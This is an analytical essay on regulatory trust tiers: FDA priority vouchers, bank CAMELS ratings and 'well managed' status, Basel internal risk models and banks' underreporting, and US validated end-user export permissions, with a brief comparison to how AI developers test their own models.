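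The evidence that early entrants get faster approval is mixed. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and others, 2010) analyzed the approval times of 1,080 new drugs submitted from 1950 to 2006. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with approval 3.6 months later. The pattern depended on traits of the disease, not of the company, which fits patient pressure better than regulatory capture. However, the sample contained only drugs that won approval, and according to the 2004 working paper, leaving out the others can mislead. In that paper's data, the tenth drug for a disease took about two months longer than the first, and even this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for broad categories of disease.

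Later drugs may also be slow to win approval because reviewers ask more of a new drug when they can compare it with older ones. UT Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) describes a review of 291 drugs approved over 35 years by Francisco Polidoro, a management professor. When the FDA had more information about older drugs for the same condition, more than half of the new ones took over 20 months to win approval, compared with 20% when it had less. If this explains the delay, politics has little to do with it.

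The advantage of experienced companies can shrink, whatever its cause. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA promised to review the most novel drugs within six months and others within twelve. In *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* (2000), Olson compared approvals before and after the change and found that reviewers became less responsive to differences between companies. In *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (2002), she reports that a company's size and experience no longer had a measurable effect among drugs approved from 1993 to 1995. Carpenter and his colleagues, whose data run to 2000, found that the effect of earlier submissions fell by half. These results suggest that a regulator with more staff and the same deadlines for everyone relies less on familiarity.

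Familiarity might also change which mistakes the FDA makes. In a later model by Carpenter and Ting (*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*), companies decide how much to test a product before submitting it. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and to reject good ones from small companies, and the pattern reverses when testing is long. So even a regulator that is right equally often about large and small companies could be too lenient with one group and too harsh on the other.

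### Priority vouchers since 2025

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much more deliberate way of favoring some applications, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company that receives one for a drug can expect a decision within one to two months of filing, while the FDA's usual targets since 1997 have been six or ten months. The criteria are the "national priorities" the drug would serve. *Inaugural Class of Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Recipients Announced* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2025) gives an open-ended list of these: addressing a public health crisis, delivering more innovative cures, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving drug manufacturing to the United States and making drugs more affordable.

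Some of these priorities concern what the drug's maker will do rather than the drug itself. When the FDA announced its second batch of vouchers, then-commissioner Marty Makary said they went to products where ["the company has agreed"](#) to steps such as lowering prices or manufacturing domestically.

That FDA announcement brought the number of recipients to 15. None of the listed priorities concerns how honest or careful a company has been, so companies earn vouchers more for cooperating with government policy than for being reliable.

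The first nine voucher recipients included Disc Medicine and Revolution Medicines, the latter for a drug in late-stage trials against pancreatic and lung cancer, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names 9 first recipients of 1- to 2-month priority review vouchers*. In December 2025 the FDA gave two more vouchers on affordability grounds, one for a pill that lowers LDL cholesterol. By June 2026 it had awarded vouchers for 22 drugs, and companies that had made pricing deals with the White House were marketing 10 of them, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026). CSPI also reports that President Trump ordered the FDA on April 18, 2026, to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and that the agency announced three such vouchers six days later.

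These facts do not prove favoritism. Lower prices are an official criterion, so we would expect companies with pricing deals to do well, and the order on psychedelics covered only drugs that met the program's criteria. But outsiders can do little to check whether the FDA turned down equally good applicants. Representative Jake Auchincloss called the program "shrouded in secrecy", and experts said the selection process was murky, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*.

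Critics object that Congress never explicitly authorized the program. The *FDA National Priority Voucher Guide*, published by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, lists members of Congress, FDA career staff and outside experts among those who question the program's legal basis, its transparency and its exposure to political influence. They also worry that nobody has shown that reviews of one to two months are safe. Supporters reply that the FDA saves time by cutting inefficiency and talking to companies more often, without lowering its standards.

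The FDA's main defense is that its usual scientific teams still review every application and reach their own recommendations, according to its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page as of August 2026. The teams discuss these recommendations with a review council, but the FDA center responsible for the product makes the final decision. CSPI objects that senior leaders, many of whom report directly to the commissioner, take part in discussions of both voucher selection and drug approval. Even if the centers decide every approval independently, the FDA's defense doesn't address how it chooses which companies get the faster review, and a few months' head start can be worth a great deal to a drug maker.

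## How bank examiners' ratings decide what a bank may do

American bank regulators have a firmer legal basis for favoring some firms than the FDA had for precertification or priority vouchers. Congress lets a banking group do more, with fewer approvals, if examiners consider it well managed. Examiners have rated banks under a common system since 1979, so banking shows how well regulators can judge companies when they have legal power, trained staff and long practice.

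### How examiners rate a bank

The rating is called CAMELS after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and liquidity is its ability to pay depositors when they want their money. Sensitivity to market risk is how badly a change in interest rates or other prices would hurt the bank. Federal and state regulators coordinate the system through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) and use it for more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

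Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 and then give the bank a composite score on the same scale. A bank with a composite of 1 or 2 is fundamentally sound. A 3 means it needs more supervision than normal, and a 5 means it will probably fail. Examiners can give some components more weight than others when they set the composite, and the rules in force since 1996 tell them to give management "special consideration".

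The management component also depends most on judgment. Examiners have traditionally looked at oversight by the board and executives, pay policies, audits and internal controls, according to Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*. Under the 1996 rules, they also consider whether the bank has capable successors for its managers and whether it acts on recommendations from auditors and supervisors. The FFIEC's proposal for new rules (Federal Register, 2026) describes an analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 which suggested that management had influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. CAMELS is therefore partly a measure of financial health and partly a conduct tier.

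Examiners disclose the ratings to a bank's directors and senior managers but not to the public. They usually issue new ratings every 12 to 18 months for banks in satisfactory condition, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. Secrecy may prevent a bad rating from starting a run on a bank, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether examiners treat similar banks alike.

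### What "well managed" status allows

Most large American banks belong to holding companies, which the Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises. The Bank Holding Company Act defines a bank or holding company as "well managed" if it has a composite rating of 1 or 2, or the equivalent under another rating system, and at least a satisfactory rating for management, if examiners give one. The Fed explained what depends on this status in a Federal Register notice (2025).

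If a holding company and all its banks are well managed and have enough capital, the company can generally choose to become a financial holding company. It may then enter businesses such as underwriting and dealing in securities. It can also start certain activities and buy certain financial companies without asking the Fed first, and the Fed processes some of its other applications faster. CAMELS ratings can also affect whether regulators let a bank merge or open branches, as Mondaq's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* notes.

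A group can lose these privileges if examiners give just one of its banks a 3 for management. The Act then requires the group to agree with the Fed on how to correct the problem. If the group doesn't correct it within 180 days, or longer if the Fed allows, the Fed can make it sell its banks or give up the wider activities. One critic of the Fed's 2025 reform pointed out that the Fed had never revoked a company's financial holding company status. In practice, the main penalty is that a group finds it harder to expand.

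The Fed estimates that large banking groups that lost well-managed status between 2020 and 2025 increased their assets by about 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and only 1.1% in the year after. Groups that kept the status throughout grew by about 6.7% a year. Lending followed the same pattern. Losing the privileges that come with the status may not explain all of the difference, since the downgraded groups were already growing more slowly. The Fed also acknowledges that the underlying problems, or the work of fixing them, could have slowed their growth.

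Regaining trust can also take longer than fixing the problem. When examiners want a bank to correct something, they issue a formal finding, which stays open until they have confirmed the correction. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) examined findings from reviews that covered several large banks at once. It reports that staff took several months to finish checking most of the corrections after banks submitted their evidence. During that time, a bank that has already fixed its problem can still look unreliable because the finding remains open.

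### How much the rating depends on the examiner

A rating that decides what a company may do should not depend much on who gives it. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested whether bank ratings do in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), using state-chartered banks. Each has both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many, the two take turns conducting the main examination, which happens every 12 or 18 months. Both supervisors use CAMELS, with the same scale and written standards.

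The rotation between state and federal examiners follows the calendar, whatever condition the bank is in, so the researchers could compare the ratings that both gave the same bank. If federal examiners had instead chosen the banks that worried them most, they would have given worse ratings even if they were no stricter.

They found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits, which suggests that the stricter examiners made them admit losses and hold more capital.

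The study also found that where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, bank failure rates were higher and banks were less likely to repay government aid. This is some evidence that the federal examiners were seeing real problems and not just being harsh, though states differ in many other ways. State examiners seemed to give more weight to local economic conditions, and some had fewer resources. The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

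Because of these differences, a bank near the boundary between 2 and 3 might keep its privileges after a state examination and lose them after a federal one a year later, without having changed much. State and federal examiners were not equally strict, even though regulators already had common written standards and decades of practice.

### Whether the ratings predict failure

Even inconsistent ratings can be useful if badly rated banks fail more often. The FFIEC's 2026 proposal cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025), who found that ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance sheets alone. Examiners evidently learn something inside a bank that its accounts don't show. The FDA never had evidence this good for its appraisals of software companies.

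However, ratings go out of date quickly. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared ratings with a statistical model that used public accounting data. When examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted the bank's survival better than its rating did. A sound bank may go 12 to 18 months between ratings, so its rating may be out of date for much of that time, although supervisors can also monitor its accounts.

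Whether a bank fails is also an imperfect test of its rating. Supervisors put pressure on banks they rate badly, and some of those banks survive because of it. Their survival makes the low rating look mistaken, when it may have helped prevent the failure.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and their investors. It failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The next month the Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which disclosed ratings and findings that are normally secret.

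The bank's parent company had grown from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. During these years examiners rated its management satisfactory, even though they repeatedly noted weaknesses in how it handled risk. A new team of examiners took over in 2021, when the company became large enough for closer supervision. They soon found serious weaknesses but did not lower the ratings right away. According to the review, the earlier ratings had established a default view that the company was well managed.

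In late 2021 supervisors issued six findings about liquidity, including how the bank tested its ability to withstand withdrawals. In May 2022 they issued three more, about its board, risk management and internal audits. They did not lower the bank's management rating to 3 until August 2022. At the same time they gave the parent company a poor grade, Deficient-1, for governance and controls under a separate rating system for large groups. They still considered the parent's capital and liquidity acceptable.

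These downgrades ended the group's well-managed status and restricted its expansion, but it had already tripled in size. In November 2022 supervisors issued a finding about interest rate risk, and they were planning to downgrade the bank for this too when it failed. By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

This was false trust, and it lasted for years even though examiners had much of the evidence they needed. The ratings changed more slowly than the findings, partly because the new team inherited a favorable view of a company that had since become much bigger and riskier. A regulator of AI could make the same mistake if it relied on the record a developer had built with much weaker models.

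Some people think the case shows that supervisors should have acted sooner on signs of poor management. Others, including one commenter on the Fed's 2025 reform, say supervisors spent their time on many minor management issues and failed to address the bank's serious weaknesses in capital and liquidity. There is some evidence for both views. Supervisors criticized the bank's governance before it collapsed, but they never rated its liquidity as deficient, and it failed because it could not pay its depositors.

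### The 2025 change for the largest banking groups

The separate system for large groups dates from 2018 and mainly covers holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Supervisors grade each company's capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Of the four grades, the top two are acceptable. Deficient-1 means that problems put the company's future soundness at significant risk but do not yet materially threaten its current condition. Deficient-2 means that problems already threaten the company's safety or have made it unsound.

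Until recently, a group lost its well-managed status if it received even one Deficient-1 grade. On November 5, 2025, the Fed voted six to one to change this, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). Since January 2026, a group with one Deficient-1 counts as well managed if its other two grades are acceptable. A group with two Deficient-1 grades or one Deficient-2 still loses the status. The Fed also stopped presuming that it would take enforcement action over a Deficient-1 and now decides case by case.

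In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 groups in the system were not well managed. The Fed estimated that the new rule would reduce this to 14, or to 10 if the separate ratings of each group's banks, which can still disqualify the group, are ignored. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reported in June 2026 that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now counted as well managed. By the Fed's estimate, the rule change alone would have raised the share to only 61% to 72%, so supervisors had probably raised some grades as well.

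The Fed mainly argued that nearly half of the largest groups could not really be badly managed when the banking system was financially strong. The groups rated not well managed even had about 3 percentage points more capital, relative to their risks, than the others. In the terms used earlier, the Fed thought the old rule produced too much false distrust. It added that its other rating systems don't let a single component decide a company's overall rating.

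The comparison of capital is weak evidence of how well a group is managed. One commenter observed that Congress made "well capitalized" and "well managed" separate tests, presumably because a company can pass one and fail the other. A badly run group might also hold more capital because its supervisors insist on it or because it can't easily expand. The Fed replied that financial strength is still relevant to whether a group can operate safely under stress.

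Opponents said governance failures are often an early sign of wider problems, and that banks would have less reason to fix a single deficiency. The Fed accepted that the incentive might weaken slightly, but argued that supervisors could still take enforcement action and that a group would still lose its status if it were downgraded again. Barr wrote in his dissent, published by the Federal Reserve (2025), that the change ["effectively redefines"](#) the term "well managed" and would weaken oversight of large banks.

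Under the new rule, Silicon Valley Bank's group would still have lost its privileges in August 2022, but only because of the bank's CAMELS rating. The law requires each bank in a group to have a satisfactory management rating, and examiners had given Silicon Valley Bank a 3. Several commenters pointed out that the bank's parent would have counted as well managed under the new rule, which is true of the parent's own grades, since it had only one Deficient-1.

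Critics also objected on legal grounds. The Act requires a satisfactory management rating "if such a rating is given", and they said that the grade for governance and controls amounted to one. The Fed answered that all three components cover aspects of management, so none of them is a management rating. Whichever side is right, the Fed changed which groups pass without any change to the statute or to how it grades each component. This shows how much discretion a regulator can have even when Congress has written the test for trust.

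### The 2026 revision of CAMELS

In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed a similar change of emphasis for CAMELS itself. The proposal would end the "special consideration" for management and drop several of the factors examiners use to judge it, including succession planning and how the bank responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. Examiners would generally rate management 3 or worse only if weak risk management had resulted in "material financial risk", the bank's reports were unreliable, it had failed to safeguard its assets or it had significantly broken the law.

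Supporters said the change would make ratings clearer and stop examiners from punishing banks for faulty paperwork. One supporter, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*, said management had been given "undue weight". If they are right, the old rules made some sound banks look untrustworthy and may have reduced lending for no good reason. The proposal cites research in which downgraded banks increased their lending much more slowly than other banks.

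Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The FFIEC itself acknowledged that banks might neglect some risk controls that no longer affected their ratings, and that the ratings could become less informative, although it thought this unlikely. Dropping a bank's response to recommendations as a rating factor seems especially hard to justify. Whether a company fixes problems after a warning is among the most direct evidence of whether a regulator can trust it, and using that evidence doesn't require predicting which problems will be expensive.

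Banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the new threshold, "material financial risk", was legally ambiguous, according to Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*. Under the proposed wording, supervisors might have had trouble justifying Silicon Valley Bank's management rating of 3, because in August 2022 they still thought its capital and liquidity acceptable. Under the Fed's 2025 rule, that rating would have been the only remaining reason for the group to lose its status.

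In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing every outstanding finding about banks' safety and soundness, and it has closed or downgraded those that do not fit its current standards. This may remove trivial complaints and let examiners concentrate on bigger dangers. But Silicon Valley Bank's findings were a better warning than its ratings, so the Fed could lose useful warnings if it can't tell in advance which findings are trivial.

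The FFIEC announced its final revisions to CAMELS on December 4, 2026. The new version keeps the basic structure and concentrates on factors that materially affect a bank's condition and risks, according to FFIEC (2026). The council can only recommend the new version, and each regulator must decide whether to adopt it. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and that its examiners will use the old system until the agency adopts a new one. The reform may also be harder to reverse because so many agencies must cooperate, as Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) suggested when the council first proposed it.

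## When regulators let banks measure their own risk

Government examiners assign CAMELS ratings. But when deciding how much capital a bank needs, many regulators let banks they trust measure much of their own risk. They do so under Basel II, a set of standards published in 2004 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators. Economists have since compared the approved banks' estimates with other banks' estimates and with actual defaults, and found that banks tended to report less risk when doing so lowered the capital they had to hold.

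### What a bank must show, and what it gains

A bank has to fund part of every loan with capital instead of borrowed money. The amount depends on the loan's risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans. At the basic requirement of 8%,

required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

A bank needs 4.0 of capital for a loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50%, but only 2.8 if the risk weight is 35%. At the lower risk weight, it could use the same 4.0 of capital to lend about 143 without asking its shareholders for more money.

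Under the standard approach, regulators set the risk weights. An unsecured loan to a company with no credit rating generally gets 100%, however safe the company is. A bank approved to use its own models estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates what share of the loan it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point. It enters these estimates into the regulators' formula, and lower estimates give a lower risk weight. Approval therefore reduces required capital most for banks whose loans are safe or look safe.

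To qualify under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, a bank must satisfy its supervisor that its models predict well and have no known material biases. It must have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years, and the ratings must play an essential part in its own lending decisions, not just in calculating capital. Employees who stand to benefit from a loan may not have the final say on its rating, and internal auditors must review the whole system every year. A bank that stops meeting the requirements must produce a plan to fix the problem or show that the problem is immaterial. Otherwise the supervisor will reconsider the bank's permission.

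This is a conduct tier with the kind of defined entry criteria that the FDA never settled on for software companies.

### Whether approved banks reported honestly

German supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the standard approach. Banks submitted default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected how much capital they had to hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this gradual approval to test the banks' honesty. They took loans of at least €1.5 million from the German credit register for 2008 to 2012 and looked for companies that had borrowed from two banks, where the estimate affected the capital requirement at only one of them.

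Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates that counted toward capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09 per 100 of unsecured lending.

The estimates that counted were also too low compared with what happened later. They averaged 1.8%, while between 2.1% and 3.0% of the borrowers defaulted, depending on the year. For loans still awaiting approval, the estimates averaged 2.6% and actual defaults ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. Behn and colleagues divided the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported risk and calculated the capital that each group would have needed if the banks had predicted defaults correctly:

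| Default probability the bank reported | Capital per 100 of unsecured lending, from the bank's estimates | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Random mistakes could explain part of this pattern, because many of the lowest estimates will be low by accident. But if random mistakes were the only cause, the highest estimates should have been too high, and they were also slightly too low. Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

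American data support the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, between 2010 and 2013. They compared fifteen banks' default estimates with the median for each loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, tended to report less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with default estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in default estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk weight by about a third.

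Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so their results can't show which banks were right. Much of the disagreement may also be harmless. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks often disagreed widely about the risk of the same loans, but that only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the others'.

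The third study covers more countries but has cruder data. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) uses annual balance sheets from 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010. After a bank won approval, its average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points, from a typical level of 51.5%. For the average bank, this was enough to raise the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

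### The innocent explanations

Risk weights can fall after approval for reasons other than cheating. Regulators had calibrated the rules so that approved banks would need slightly less capital on average, to compensate them for the cost of building models. A bank may also have moved into safer loans, or found that its old loans were safer than the standard weights implied. Or its models might have been wrong, as many financial models were before the 2008 crisis.

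Mariathasan and Merrouche could not fully rule out that risk weights fell because banks moved into safer loans. Few banks published enough detail about their lending, and in one test that took account of it, with only 148 observations, the fall was no longer statistically significant. Other results are harder to explain without manipulation. The fall was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was also smaller in countries with stronger rules for external auditors and larger where supervisors had many approved banks to watch, whereas an honest modeling error should not depend much on who is checking. Weakly capitalized banks that had approval and later failed reported falling risk beforehand, while failing banks without approval reported rising risk. The researchers conclude that manipulation explains part of the decline, and their data do not seem to support a stronger claim.

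The German and American studies avoid the question of safer loans by comparing estimates for the same borrower, but they face another problem. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will probably offer it the best terms and win its business. The risk estimates for new loans would then be too low even if every bank were honest. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but doubt it is the whole explanation, because banks charged higher interest on loans in approved portfolios, even to the same company in the same year. The banks seem to have known about risks their estimates left out. The interest-rate evidence is somewhat weaker than the rest, since the researchers had to infer the rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

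In the American study, the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained after Plosser and Santos accounted for how selective each bank was. It also held for banks that were leading the loan, which had less freedom to pick only borrowers they liked. Over time, each bank's estimates tended to be lower when its own capital was lower, which suggests that the link doesn't just reflect bolder banks holding less capital and seeing less danger. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces disagreement between banks' estimates to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives.

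There is strong evidence, at least in Germany, that approved banks underestimated risk, and good but not conclusive evidence that they did so knowingly. Few banks can have simply changed the numbers. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a bank's estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, and supervisors would have noticed such a drop. The bias was mostly in new loans. In 2010, banks underestimated defaults by about a percentage point more on loans granted in the year after the reform than on loans granted in the year before it. One possibility is that loan officers stopped recording unfavorable impressions, such as doubts about a borrower's managers, once those impressions raised the bank's capital requirement.

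The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, so the supervisors' entry test had picked out real skill. But the approved models understated the overall level of risk. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, and they could not see the interest rates that might have revealed this. The worry for regulators of other industries is that a firm can pass a fair test of competence and then become less reliable because of what passing allows it to do.

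The policy also put smaller banks at a disadvantage. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study applied for approval, mostly because the models were expensive to build and run. Those 45 then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

### A limit on what trust can save

In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to keep internal models but restrict them. Its main new limit, the output floor, stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

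Suppose all of a bank's loans resemble the earlier loan of 100 and the standard risk weight is 50%. The standard capital requirement is 4.0, so the floor is 2.9. If the bank's model gives a risk weight of 35%, the floor raises the requirement from 2.8 to 2.9. If the model gives 20%, the floor raises it from 1.6 to 2.9. However low its estimates, the bank can't reduce its requirement by more than 1.1 per 100 of loans.

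The floor works without proof that a bank was dishonest. But it also binds banks whose loans really are as safe as they estimate, which is a form of false distrust. It doesn't prevent smaller underestimates, because a bank above the floor still gains by lowering its risk estimates. Supervisors could write the models themselves, but Behn and colleagues doubt this would solve the problem, since banks would shift their lending toward risks the official model missed.

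The EU began phasing in the floor in January 2025. Under its Capital Requirements Regulation, the floor is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, although some temporary relief lasts until the end of 2032. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority plans to start at 60% in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030.

The United States may stop using internal models for lending. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements with both internal models and a standardized method, and must meet the stricter result. In March 2026 regulators proposed a single standardized calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The proposal would end the use of internal models for credit risk, so a floor on their results would have no purpose there, and it rejects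 a floor for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Withdrawing this trust need not make the rules stricter overall. The Federal Reserve (2026) expected the proposal and two related ones to modestly reduce capital in the banking system. On December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finalize the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

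### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Frontier developers also measure their own risk. They run many of the safety tests on their models, and under their safety frameworks the results help determine when they can release a model and with what safeguards. Like a bank, a developer knows more about its product than any official does, has much discretion over how to test it, and benefits from a reassuring result. If a government gave faster approvals to developers whose own tests looked good, it would add to the incentive to produce reassuring results, much as Basel II did for banks.

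AI developers' safety tests are harder to check than banks' risk estimates because there is less evidence to check them against. Researchers could catch the German banks because thousands of companies default in ordinary years, and because several banks had rated the same borrower. A developer releases only a few major models a year, and the disasters that matter most may never have happened before, so nobody can calculate how often unsafe models pass its tests. The developer is also usually the only company that tests a model thoroughly before release, unless outside auditors get similar access.

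Errors also have different consequences for banks and AI developers. A bank that underestimates its risk by a quarter has less capital to absorb losses, but it still has some, and supervisors can ask for more later. A developer that wrongly concludes that its model cannot help someone build a weapon may have nothing equivalent to limit the harm.

An output floor for AI would need a standard calculation, and regulators do not have one. They could still borrow the idea by setting minimum safeguards that apply regardless of a developer's own test results. A developer with good results could then skip some precautions but not all of them.

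Regulators could also copy the comparison with interest rates, by which banks' reports to their supervisors were checked against what the banks did when their own money was at stake. If a developer reported that a model was poor at finding software flaws while its sales staff promoted that skill to security companies, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the test results behind both statements.

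## Export permissions for validated foreign companies

Since 2007, the US Commerce Department's Validated End-User program has let some foreign companies receive sensitive American goods without a license for each sale. Unlike bank supervisors, who can enter the banks they trust, the department's officials may be able to inspect a foreign factory only if the local government lets them in. The program has written criteria and a fairly secure legal basis, but in 2025 the department removed three chip factories from it without accusing any of them of misconduct.

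### How a company becomes a validated end-user

Many goods have both civilian and military uses, including some of the machines that make computer chips. American exporters generally need a license to send them to China. The program offers an alternative, which the department's export control agency set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). The agency approves the foreign buyer in advance, and any American exporter can then ship it the approved items. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) explains how this blanket authorization differs from a single license:

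| | Single license | Validated end-user status |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission | The American exporter | The foreign company |
| What it covers | Specified items from one exporter to one recipient | Approved items from any American exporter to approved sites |
| What officials review beforehand | Each application | The company, once |
| How officials check afterwards | Visits to verify some shipments | Regular reviews of records, plus site visits if officials want them |

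To apply, a company lists the items it wants and the sites where it will use them, and agrees to visits by American officials. An exporter can also apply on its behalf. Commerce staff check the company's ownership, licensing history, past enforcement trouble and compliance plan, and whether the items suit its business. They also consult the intelligence agencies. A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce then decides whether the company is a reliable recipient of controlled goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End User Program FAQs*.

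The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules list what the committee should consider. It considers whether the company has a record of exclusively appropriate uses, has complied with US export controls, can meet the program's conditions, and accepts on-site reviews. It also considers the company's relationships with other companies and its government's export control policy, which the company can do little about. What counts as good conduct depends partly on the country. Appropriate uses in China are civilian ones, while a validated company in India may also use the goods for military purposes.

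The committee must vote unanimously to admit a company or to add items to its permission, but a simple majority can remove either, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. These rules make trusted status harder to gain than to lose, which suits a regulator more worried about trusting the wrong company than about rejecting a trustworthy one. The committee has 30 days to decide on a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

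The bureau openly meant the program as a reward, saying that companies with civilian credentials and good records would ["enjoy better access to controlled technology than their competitors"](#). Some commenters feared that a company whose application failed would end up on an unofficial blacklist. In response, the bureau stated in the rule that a failed application creates no new license requirement and does not make the company ineligible for ordinary licenses. The bureau rejected a proposal to give trusted American exporters a "gold card" for sales to any qualified Chinese customer, because it wanted to decide for itself which customers qualified. It also refused to make the process easier for Chinese subsidiaries of American companies.

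Two commenters said the bureau lacked the statutory authority to issue the rule, which also tightened some controls on exports to China. The main export control law had lapsed in 2001, so the bureau relied on an executive order that used emergency powers to keep the old system going. Congress provided a firmer basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government require "licenses or other authorizations" for exports. The FDA had no comparable freedom when it tried to precertify software companies. The bureau's discretion still has limits: for instance, the permissions can't cover goods controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons, because a statute requires a license to send those to China.

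### Early doubts about the chosen companies

The department approved its first five companies in October 2007. Three months later, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *In China We Trust?* (2008) argued that two of the five did not meet the program's own criteria. It objected mainly to who owned them.

One was Hua Hong NEC, a chip maker that the state-owned China Electronics Corporation controlled through a chain of companies. The parent also made military electronics, and in 2006 the State Department had punished another of its subsidiaries under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. The other, BHA Aerocomposite Parts, partly belonged to a state-owned manufacturer of Chinese fighters and bombers. Its other owners were Boeing and Hexcel, two American companies that had recently paid fines over alleged export violations.

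The Wisconsin Project worried that a validated company could order more equipment than it needed and pass the surplus to a military affiliate. Officials might learn of the shipments only from annual reports, and the company might lose only its validated status. The group did not show that either company had done this. But the program was supposed to select companies that officials could trust without reviewing each shipment, and the ownership of these two gave officials reason to doubt them.

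The group also suspected that the department had been too eager to reduce its paperwork. The first five companies had accounted for 18% of the value of licensed exports to China in 2006, so approving them was likely to eliminate many license applications. The department does not seem to have changed its mind about Hua Hong NEC. When the company later merged with another validated chip maker, the department gave the new company validated status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition, Removals, and Revisions to the List of Validated End-Users*.

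### Whether officials could check

GAO asked whether the department could find out if a validated company broke its promises. The department had called on-site reviews critical to the program. But in October 2007 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce prohibited Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission, so a company's consent to a review was not enough on its own.

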